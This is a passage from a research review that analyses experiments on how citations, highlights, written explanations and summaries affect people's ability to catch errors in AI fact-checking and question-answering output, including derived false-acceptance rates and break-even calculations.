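The four people checked 48 summaries with the tool and 48 without it. They found 79.4 percent of the wrong words with the tool and 62.2 percent without, a statistically significant difference. They could read the full article either way. But the tool showed evidence, error marks and suggested corrections together, and a user could have accepted one of the corrections without reading any of the highlighted sentences, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence helped.

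Krishna and colleagues don't report separately how well people found errors that the tool had missed, and the overall figure leaves this open. Suppose the tool marked a share r of the wrong words and users accepted all those marks. The share they found among the remaining errors would be:

(0.794 − r) / (1 − r)

In the researchers' earlier evaluation, the tool marked 40 percent of wrong words across all kinds of document and 55 percent in summaries of news articles. If it marked 40 percent here, users found 66 percent of the errors it missed, slightly more than the 62 percent they found without help. If it marked 55 percent, they found only 54 percent of the errors it missed. Those errors may also have been harder to see than the ones it marked. The result could therefore mean either that users stayed alert or that they relaxed wherever the tool had marked nothing.

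The study also doesn't report how often users marked correct words as wrong. Someone who marked every word would find all the errors, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove better judgement. This is probably a small concern here, because about 99 percent of the words the tool marked in news summaries in the earlier evaluation were wrong. A tool that raised more false alarms could also improve detection while leading people to reject correct claims. Since everyone had three minutes, the study doesn't measure whether the tool saves time.

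### Verdicts shown with the data behind them

An experiment on claims about data comes closer to how a fact-checker presents its results. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for claims about clickstreams, which are records of which pages a website's visitors open and in what order. The system stores each step of its calculation. A reader who hovers over a number in a claim sees the steps and results behind it, such as which visitors the system counted and how many reached the checkout.

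The source here is a dataset, so the citation leads to a calculation instead of a quotation. The reviewer still has to decide whether the displayed result matches the claim and covers the right group of people.

Each of the two experiments had 90 participants, all of whom did some data analysis in their jobs. Thirty saw the cited steps and results, 30 saw the code and its output, and 30 saw only the claims. Everyone rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), then rated how reliable the chatbot's facts seemed and how well they understood its steps, also from −3 to +3.

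All ten claims in the first experiment were correct. In the second, the researchers altered four of them. Two misstated a correct result. For example, the calculation gave 1,844 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, but the claim gave over 2,000 times as many. In the other two, the calculation left out a step. One of these claims gave email as the source of 45 percent of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the figure was for all ages.

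For participants with citations, the interface highlighted each of these errors in red, both in the claim and in the calculation. The average ratings were:

| Rating | Citations | Code | Claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: accuracy of correct claims | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Experiment 1: overall reliability | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| Experiment 1: understanding | 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: accuracy of correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
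| Experiment 2: accuracy of wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Experiment 2: overall reliability | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |
| Experiment 2: understanding | 1.77 | 1.90 | 0.97 |

Because the first experiment had no wrong claims, it can't show whether citations improved people's judgement or only their trust. The ratings for citations and code were also close, and the difference in perceived accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

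The second experiment included both correct and wrong claims and reported them separately. Participants with citations rated correct claims almost five points higher than wrong ones. Participants who saw only the claims rated wrong ones half a point higher than correct ones, which isn't surprising, since they had nothing to check them against. The two groups therefore also differed in their access to the source.

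The larger problem is that the red highlighting was always right, so participants could have given the red claims low ratings without looking at any data. The experiment had no condition with only highlighting or only data, so we can't attribute the whole five-point gap to the cited data. The experiment also shows only how people respond to a checker that makes no mistakes.

The group that saw code is a better test of evidence without a verdict, because nothing marked the wrong claims for them. They rated correct claims 2.40 and wrong ones 0.03, so the evidence evidently helped them, even though 16 of the 30 had no coding experience or described themselves as beginners. But a rating near zero means that on average they couldn't decide whether the wrong claims were accurate, and they still rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 when four of its ten claims were wrong. One participant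 thought the facts seemed accurate because they mostly matched the code's output.

The claim about people aged 45 to 70 would make a good test of whether reviewers can catch a mistaken checker. Suppose the checker left the age filter out of its calculation and highlighted the claim as correct. The reviewer would see a real calculation that gives 45 percent and would have to notice that the filter was missing. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the nausea rate without its heading has to notice that the rate applies only to the high-dose group. Law and colleagues could have run this test with their existing materials by changing the highlighting from red to blue.

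Law and colleagues also measured how accurate claims seemed to people, not what people did about them. Someone who doubts a claim may still let it through, and Law and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognizes a wrong claim may not know how to correct it. As related evidence on reliance, they cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable web sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers to factual questions, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

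### Summaries in place of full pages

If short evidence helps mainly because there is less to read, a summary might work as well as a quotation. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared full web pages with summaries by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model released in 2024. The study used 120 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Workers saw a list of search results for each statement. Clicking a result opened the full page for 100 workers and the summary for another 100.

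Workers given full pages and workers given summaries both chose the same rating as PolitiFact 31 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing. They averaged about 142 seconds per statement with full pages and about 123 with summaries, so summaries allowed roughly 15 percent more judgments in the same time. The paper concludes that summaries allow nearly double the number of judgments, but its results don't support that.

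Summaries didn't change the balance of errors much either. According to the paper's published counts, workers rated statements that PolitiFact had called "False" or "Pants on Fire" as at least half true in 36 percent of cases with full pages and 34 percent with summaries. They made the opposite mistake, rating a "True" or "Mostly True" statement as mostly false or worse, in 17 percent of cases with full pages and 18 percent with summaries.

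Workers agreed with one another more when they read summaries, but they were no more accurate. If a team tries shorter evidence and its reviewers agree more, that doesn't prove they are making better decisions, because they may be drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same summary.

About 85 percent of workers in each condition clicked no further than the first search result. These workers weren't reading all the evidence, so summaries can't have saved them from doing so. If reviewers treat a checker's citations the same way, they will often decide based on the first cited passage and may miss a qualifying sentence in the third.

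The study compares forms of evidence but not ways of reviewing a checker, since workers saw no machine verdict. Workers in the summary group read a model's summary of the page instead of the page's own text. If a summary had left out a condition, they couldn't have recovered it by reading the summary carefully. A quoted passage can also mislead by omission, but a reviewer can open the source at that passage and read on.

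### What carries over to a checker's own citations

The time savings are the more consistent result. Median time fell by 22 percent when workers had snippets from a story, and average time fell by 38 percent when readers answering questions about flawed medical summaries had links. Even model-written summaries of web pages cut average time by 13 percent. Overall accuracy did not fall, but these people were only answering a question or rating a statement. A reviewer who also has to check that nothing else in the source qualifies the cited passage will save less time.

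How much the evidence improved accuracy depended on what it showed people. Snippets for both answers improved accuracy modestly under time pressure. Links improved it substantially when they led straight to a passage that conflicted with the summary, though that result came from few participants and questions. Summaries of web pages did not improve it. The gains with the checking tool and the highlighted data claims were also large, but in both studies the machine pointed out errors as well as showing evidence.

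The results for two-sided snippets are the hardest to apply to a fact-checker. In the debate study, a writer who had read the whole story picked the best evidence for the right answer, and every worker who saw snippets saw that evidence. If a fact-checker worked the same way, a reviewer of the nausea claim would see both the sentence that gives 12 percent at the high dose and the one that gives 8 percent for all patients. But a checker that has wrongly returned "supported" will probably show only the first sentence, so the reviewer won't see the evidence that would reveal the error. Neither debate study tested this by showing some people only the snippets for the wrong answer.

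In one respect, judging was harder in the debate studies than in ordinary review. In the first study, writers earned 50 cents each time a pilot judge chose a wrong answer they had argued for, and only 10 cents for a right one, so they had good reason to pick misleading snippets. A checker's bad citation is usually a mistake and may be easier to see through. But people in the studies knew that one of the two answers was always wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who has just approved fifty correct verdicts. An experiment with highlighted chain-of-thought, discussed later, tested the effect of highlighting when the model's answer is wrong.

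Whether the positive results carry over also depends on where the checker goes wrong. Sometimes it misreads the passage it cites. For example, it may mark the claim that 12 percent of patients had nausea as supported but cite a sentence that gives 8 percent. The reviewer can then see the conflict by comparing the claim with the passage, as the readers of the medical summaries could, so the passage should help unless the word "supported" stops the reviewer from looking.

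Other errors, such as the high-dose figure shown without its heading, produce no visible conflict. These experiments don't suggest that the cited passage would help a reviewer catch such errors, and it might make searching the report seem unnecessary. Besides showing headings, a checker could cite the strongest passage against its own verdict. That would restore part of the two-sided display that helped people in the debate study, but only when the checker finds the opposing passage.

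## Cited passages compared with written explanations

A cited passage gives the reviewer something to compare with the claim. A written explanation, in which the model argues for a verdict, also gives the reviewer a conclusion. For the nausea claim, a checker could show the table row that lists nausea in 24 of 200 patients. Or it could write, "The claim is supported, because the report gives a nausea rate of 12 percent on the drug." A reviewer who sees the row still has to calculate the rate and check that the row covers the right patients. With the explanation, the checker has already done both, and the reviewer may not notice if it did them badly.

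Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who tested both kinds of help, connect this difference to older research on how people work with automated systems. In that research, machines that gather information usually improve people's performance, but machines that recommend decisions can make people worse at noticing and recovering from the machines' errors. The usual explanation is that people become complacent, and that they know less about the case because they have done less of the work themselves.

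A fact-checker's display usually does some of each. Even without an explanation, the word "supported" is a recommendation, and citing only the high-dose sentence presents one side of the case. To interpret the experiments, we therefore need to know whether each group saw source text, a verdict, an explanation or some combination.

### Full article, three paragraphs or an explanation

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check information that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as where the reported study took place and what it found. Participants marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

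One group of 54 people could open the full article. The other two groups, also of 54 people each, could not. One of them had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the other had an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. One article reports that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130 percent. The wrong answer for this article was a 35 percent rise in breeding success.

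| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers when only 70 percent were right.

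The last two rows are arithmetic from the published averages, not results that the paper states. Let a be the share of answers accepted and c the share of judgments that were correct. Let h be the share of right answers accepted, and f the share of wrong answers accepted, which is the false acceptance rate. Since 70 percent of the answers were right:

a = 0.7h + 0.3f

c = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes h and gives:

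f = ((a − c) / 0.3 + 1) / 2

For the explanation group, a − c = 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 0.60. The rates could be off by a few points, because 30 percent was an average across participants. The paper's tests on the wrong answers are consistent with this calculation. People given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. The gap was 1.78 standard deviations with the paragraph group and 1.18 with the full-article group.

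Participants' own ratings barely reflected the problem. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group, and people trusted the explanations about as much as others trusted the paragraphs or the article. But trust in the system that produced the answers was higher with explanations, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 with paragraphs and 4.1 with the article.

### How far the 60 percent applies to a fact-checker

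The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, so they expected an independent check but often received an argument for the answer.

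A checker with neutral instructions would write fewer bad explanations. But when its verdict is wrong, its explanation will normally argue for the wrong conclusion, whatever its instructions. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how people react to a checker's mistakes, but not to how often a checker makes them.

The 60 percent figure is harder to apply because participants who were given explanations had no source article to check them against. The experiment shows what happens when an explanation replaces the source, but people reviewing a fact-checker can usually open the source, and some of them would do so.

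The 19 percent for paragraphs may be too optimistic, because a keyword search chose the paragraphs regardless of whether they supported the answer. A search for the wrong answer about the capercaillie, for example, would probably find the paragraph with the true figures, since the answer and the paragraph both mention feeding predators. A checker that has wrongly accepted a claim might instead cite passages that seem to support it.

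For short facts, such as the place of the study, the display made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). People with explanations accepted more of these answers than people with the article, while people with paragraphs accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when the paragraphs don't contain enough to confirm it, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

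The claim that nausea was the most common side effect is one of these complex claims. If the cited paragraphs left out the rates of other side effects, a cautious reviewer would reject the verdict even if it were correct. With a fluent explanation, a reviewer might accept an incorrect verdict.

### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment tested fact-checking with mistakes that a model had actually made. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Half of the claims were true, and each needed at least two sentences of evidence. They came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players.

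Five groups of 16 people each saw a different display. The first saw only the claim. The second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, from an automatic search. The third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5-turbo, which was given the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two arguments by that model, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, with citations linking them.

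The model's single explanation gave the right answer for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when that explanation was right and when it was wrong. The claims are divided the same way for every group, including those who never saw the explanation.

| Display | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
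| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people were right 74 percent of the time with explanations and 73 percent with paragraphs. They took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people were right 35 percent of the time, less often than people who saw only the claim. Since there were only two possible answers, they followed the wrong explanation the other 65 percent of the time. This is close to the 60 percent derived from the later study, although the tasks and models were different.

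People often wrote that they had found an explanation convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41 percent of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The explanation called the claim false but then gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as the place of death and the Bronx as the place of burial. Current models probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. That would mean fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones would lack the clue that people relied on most.

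### Adding passages or a second argument

Showing the passages alongside an explanation might protect people when the explanation is wrong. In this experiment, adding them raised accuracy on wrong explanations from 35 to 43 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Si and colleagues say in their introduction that the combination significantly reduced overreliance, which means accepting machine output that is wrong, but their test doesn't support that. With 16 people in each group, the study is also too small to rule out a useful effect.

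Among people who had both the paragraphs and the explanation and overruled a wrong explanation, 64 percent relied on the paragraphs. Others saw the same paragraphs and still followed the wrong explanation. Reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so adding the explanation to the paragraphs saved no time.

The paragraphs could also lead people to reject a correct explanation. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. The explanation listed nine tours and said that the evidence didn't support eleven. One participant read the paragraphs, found a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true. No single paragraph could settle the question, which is usually the difficulty in checking that a claim is unsupported.

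Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance more clearly. On claims where the single explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35 to 56 percent, but where it was right, accuracy fell from 87 to 73 percent. Both changes were statistically significant. People mostly chose the side that sounded more convincing. One false claim ranked Joe Torre, a baseball manager, third in career wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, but some people believed the argument for it, which simply ranked him third.

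Showing quotations for both sides would have prevented that error, because no paragraph says that Torre was third. In the 2022 debate study, people did better with snippets for both answers than with the story alone. Quotations for both sides may therefore work better than written explanations for both sides, but neither experiment compared them directly.

### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

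In both studies, overall accuracy was nearly the same with source text as with explanations, but this similarity depends on how often the machine was wrong.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did 8 points better with explanations than with paragraphs when the explanation was right, and 19 points worse when it was wrong. If p is the share of explanations that are right, the two displays break even when 8p = 19(1 − p), which gives p = 0.70. The same calculation for the study by Irons and colleagues gives 0.74. The actual shares were 0.78 in the first experiment and 0.70 in the second, so both were near their break-even points.

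The total would be very different for a checker that is right 95 percent of the time. The table applies the rates derived from Irons and colleagues' study to 1,000 verdicts from such a checker, 50 of them wrong.

| Result | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 839 | 952 |
| Right verdicts rejected | 151 | 18 |
| Wrong verdicts approved | 10 | 30 |

The explanation would lead to 113 more correct decisions but three times as many approved errors. On these numbers, paragraphs are the better choice if approving a wrong verdict does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a drug summary, where a needless rejection wastes a few minutes and an approved error may reach patients.

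The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way when errors become rare, which is doubtful. They might grow less careful with either display.

### Evidence beside every verdict

A larger experiment found no such harm from explanations. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

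Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

| Measure | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

On average, people used 73.4 percent of the right verdicts and 35.7 percent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people also have the evidence.

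However, the experiment can't show what the evidence contributed, because every group had it. Testing that would have required a group with verdicts and explanations but no documents. People reported using the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen, but that doesn't show whether it improved them.

Explanations may also do a small amount of harm. People used wrong verdicts 4 points more often with a verdict explanation than without one. Each group had 69 people, with four wrong verdicts per person. A rough calculation that treats all their decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could range from a 4-point reduction to a 12-point increase. This range excludes an effect as large as the one in Irons and colleagues' study, but not one that would matter in a large review operation.

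Overall, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People opened sources far less often in studies where they had to follow links to outside pages. In this study, the documents were one click away in the same window. The explanations also quoted the documents, which may have prompted people to open them.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never repay the energy used to build it. According to the explanation for the verdict "false", the claim came from a misquotation. The explanation included the original quotation, which said that a windmill at a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less". A reader could judge the claim from that quotation or look it up in the document. This may be why people with explanations opened fewer documents but did not use noticeably more wrong verdicts.

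The certainty figure had a clearer effect than the written explanations. People used 62.6 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level, so in this experiment the figure did not indicate which verdicts were right.

Some features of the design make the results hard to apply to ordinary review. Each piece of evidence was a document rather than a short passage chosen by the checker, so readers could find context that a citation would omit. The researchers also hid the names of the sources, whereas a real reviewer could see whether a number came from a medical journal or an anonymous blog. Participants were told to treat all the sources as reasonably reliable, but many looked for other signs of quality, and some took the presence of statistics as one.

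### Crowdworkers and journalists

The reviewer's own knowledge can also limit overreliance. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists on eight news items. Participants rated each item's truthfulness, then saw a simulated AI system's rating and could change their own. The system rated two of the items incorrectly.

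One version of the display showed only the rating. Another added highlights of checkable statements and emotional language, plus a score for how hard the text was to read. A third added a short written explanation. People, not a model, prepared the highlights and explanations to represent what a good future system might produce.

The simulated system was 75 percent accurate. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent after they saw its output, while journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88 to 89 percent. On the two items the system got wrong, both groups became less accurate after seeing its rating, but journalists followed it much less than crowdworkers. This is evidence that expertise partly protects reviewers from the system's errors, though the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 27 journalists.

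Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that written explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Their tests of blind trust compare right and wrong ratings across all three displays together, so they show that people followed some wrong ratings, but not that the explanations caused it. Both the explanations and the highlights increased how much crowdworkers said they trusted the system, but people can trust a system more and still catch its mistakes.

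The claim that explanations brought crowdworkers close to expert level is weak too. The difference in accuracy between crowdworkers and journalists wasn't statistically significant with explanations, but it wasn't significant with the bare rating either (p = 0.06). No version had more than ten journalists, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why the studies disagree about overreliance

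The studies gave different people different things to compare, and much of the disagreement follows from that.

| Study | Share of machine outputs that were wrong | Source text shown with the explanation | Wrong outputs accepted with an explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | 30% | None | 60% (derived) | 19% with paragraphs, 26% with the article (derived) |
| Si and colleagues | 22% | None, or ten paragraphs | 65%, or 57% with paragraphs | The groups without an explanation saw no verdict |
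| Warren and colleagues | 50% | Two documents | 32% to 39%, depending on the explanation | 36% with verdict, certainty and documents |

False acceptance rates were highest in groups that had an explanation but no source text. The rate fell a little when Si and colleagues added source paragraphs, and it was lowest in the study by Warren and colleagues, which put documents beside every explanation. This suggests that source text helps, but comparisons between studies are weak evidence because the studies also differed in many other ways.

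The difference in comparison groups probably matters more. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the group without explanations still saw the model's verdict and its certainty, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to those. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the group with only paragraphs saw no verdict, so adding an explanation meant adding both a verdict and an argument for it. The harm they found may come mainly from the verdict. If so, a checker that shows "supported" next to a quotation, with no explanation, could cause much of the same overreliance.

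The studies also gave people different ways to reject an answer. In Irons and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether the answer was right or wrong, and in Si and colleagues' study, whether the claim was true or false. Warren and colleagues let people choose "do more research" whenever they felt unsure. Participants declined 26.6 percent of the right verdicts, so declining a wrong one doesn't prove that they had found the error. The option resembles real work, where a reviewer can often put a doubtful claim aside, but it makes the 35.7 percent look better than a forced choice might have.

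The explanations also differed. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted the evidence and named the document each quotation came from, and the researchers had edited them for consistency. Readers could use these explanations as a guide to the documents. Readers in Irons and colleagues' study had only the explanation. The error rate may also have mattered, since people who see wrong verdicts on half the claims have more reason to be suspicious.

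An experiment could separate these causes by showing people the same claims and the same wrong verdicts, with every combination of the verdict label, the explanation and the passage present or absent. For a fact-checker, the most important comparison is between a verdict with a passage and the same verdict with both the passage and an explanation. Warren and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they used whole documents instead of passages.

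Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to give reviewers the source text and tie any explanation to it. An explanation can save time by locating the passage or spelling out an abbreviation, and a reviewer can check both quickly. Reviewers can't rely on it to include the qualification that makes a verdict wrong, because a checker that had detected the qualification would probably have given a different verdict.

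Irons and colleagues propose testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a decision. For the nausea claim, a checker could list the patients, dose and period in the claim beside those in the passage. If it wrote "all patients on the drug" on one side and "high-dose group" on the other, the reviewer could see the mismatch even if the checker's verdict was "supported". The checker might fill in the list wrongly, so the screen would still have to show the heading and the table row.

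## When a citation reassures people without being checked

Showing a table row beside a verdict helps only the reviewers who read it. Someone who sees a link next to the word "supported" but doesn't open it learns nothing about the trial, yet may still find the verdict more believable because it has a source. A citation can therefore serve as evidence for people who read it and as a signal of reliability for people who don't. Both effects favour approval when the verdict is right, but when it is wrong, reading the passage may reveal the mistake, while seeing only the link may make people more likely to accept it.

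### Separating the evidence from the signal

Suppose reviewers approve a share a of the wrong verdicts that have no citation. With a citation on the screen, a share q of the reviewers read it and approve a share r of the wrong verdicts. The others don't read it and approve a share u. If both groups would have behaved alike without the citation, it changes the false acceptance rate by:

q(r − a) + (1 − q)(u − a)

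The first term is the effect of the evidence and the second is the effect of the signal. With invented rates of 60 percent for a, 30 percent for r and 70 percent for u, false acceptance falls from 60 to 50 percent if half the reviewers read the citation. If only a tenth of them read it, false acceptance rises from 60 to 66 percent.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a citation's mere presence by giving some people irrelevant citations, such as passages that belong to other claims. These contain no evidence for the verdict, so if people accept more verdicts with them than with no citation, the citation's presence must be the cause. Researchers can also record which sources people open and compare the decisions of those who opened them with those of people who didn't. This is weaker evidence, because people who open sources may be more careful or may already doubt the verdict.

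### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how irrelevant citations affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. The 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, displayed as small numerals. For some of the participants who saw citations, these were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. The rest were given irrelevant citations, which were pages found for earlier participants' questions. People saw a page's address only if they moved the mouse over its numeral.

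Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In the paper's regression, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust. But the regression figures imply a gain of about 0.1 points for random citations over none, which the paper doesn't test and which could easily be chance.

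The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. A person who never moved the mouse over a numeral saw the same thing in both conditions, and participants checked only 9.8 percent of the answers that had citations. If checking caused the whole difference, it must have lowered the ratings of checked answers by almost three points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than a point below cited answers in general. Most of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the groups, so the gap between any citation and none, about 0.4 points, is a better estimate of how much the presence of citations raises ratings. That estimate is also less certain than it looks, because each person gave ten ratings and the analysis treats them as independent.

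Ding and colleagues also found that people had less trust in the answers they had checked. This could mean that checking reduces trust, or that distrust leads people to check. Some checks may also have been accidental. Of the people who saw five numerals, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one, but a mouse is also more likely to pass over a numeral by chance when there are five. The study shows that citations reassure people slightly, but it didn't record whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show that citations lead people to accept more errors.

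### Links that most people left closed

The best evidence on how citations affect people's errors comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with answers from a fictional AI system, half of them wrong. Each of the system's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers had looked through the linked pages and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI system.

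| AI system's answer | Neither | Links | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation and by 6 points with one. They also raised agreement with right answers, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Still, people accepted at least two thirds of the wrong answers in every condition. This was partly because the researchers had picked questions that people in a pilot got wrong more than half the time, so many participants probably found the wrong answer plausible from the start.

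People opened a link for 22 to 28 percent of the answers that had links, depending on the condition, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. We can use the published figures to estimate roughly how much of the effect came from opening links and how much from their presence alone. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, people accepted 80.5 percent of wrong answers without links, 75.8 percent when links were present but unopened, and 63.0 percent when they had opened at least one. Since they opened links for a quarter of the wrong answers, the formula above attributes 4.4 percentage points of the reduction in acceptance to opened links and 3.5 to unopened ones.

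So unopened links did not make people accept more wrong answers here, as they would have if their only effect were to make answers seem reliable. The difference between 80.5 and 75.8 percent could be chance, and the people who left links closed may already have differed from the others. But these figures do not support the idea that a link does harm whenever nobody opens it.

Participants' ratings show that links reassured them even when the answer was wrong. When a wrong answer was a single sentence with no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 47 percent. People's confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43, although some of that confidence came from people who had read a source and rightly rejected the AI system's answer. When wrong answers had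 links, people who left them closed rated the justification at 4.87, compared with 4.08 among people who opened one.

In written comments, 29 participants also said they had departed from the AI system's answer when it gave no sources. In fact-checking, this habit would make people less likely to accept correct "unsupported" verdicts, which often have no passage to quote.

The benefit Kim and colleagues found for people's decisions depends on the quality of the links. If the cited pages had been irrelevant, people who opened them would have had less help correcting their mistakes, while people who didn't would have been just as reassured. Earlier sections showed that a checker's citations often don't fully support what it says, so its reviewers should expect a smaller benefit.

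### Faster decisions with highlights

Highlights are harder to ignore than links because they appear in the text people are already reading. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied highlights in chain-of-thought answers, where a model writes out its reasoning before giving a result. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the phrases in its answer that rely on those facts. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace each highlighted phrase back to the question.

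The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers responded to arithmetic problems and questions about a passage. One group saw answers with highlights, and the other saw answers from the same pool with the highlights removed. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| Measure | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
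| Mean time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent for the other group. The paper reports no significance tests. If its margins are standard deviations between students and the groups were about equal in size, the highlight group's worse performance on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.01), though its improvement on right answers easily could be (p of about 0.4).

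A scoring rule may have exaggerated the loss. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect", which counts as a success if the answer was wrong. The group without highlights was slower and probably ran out of time more often, so some of its 72 percent may come from students who hadn't decided. The same rule would have lowered that group's score on right answers, so the benefit of highlights there is more doubtful too.

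Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that students accepted. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage described three, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A student who checked only that the highlighted phrases matched would have found nothing wrong with either answer.

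Both groups could read the whole question, so the students with highlights did not lack evidence. The highlights may have made the answers look reliable, or they may have drawn attention away from the third field goal and the multiplication. Repeating the experiment with highlights on random phrases would help distinguish the two explanations. If random highlights also raised acceptance, the appearance of support would be enough to explain at least part of the effect.

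Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve users' overall accuracy, because models are usually right. Given the rates in the table, this is true when more than about 75 percent of the answers are right, which is close to the break-even points for written explanations in the previous section. But a reviewer looking for the remaining errors would miss more of them with highlights than without.

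### Less trust, but no more editing

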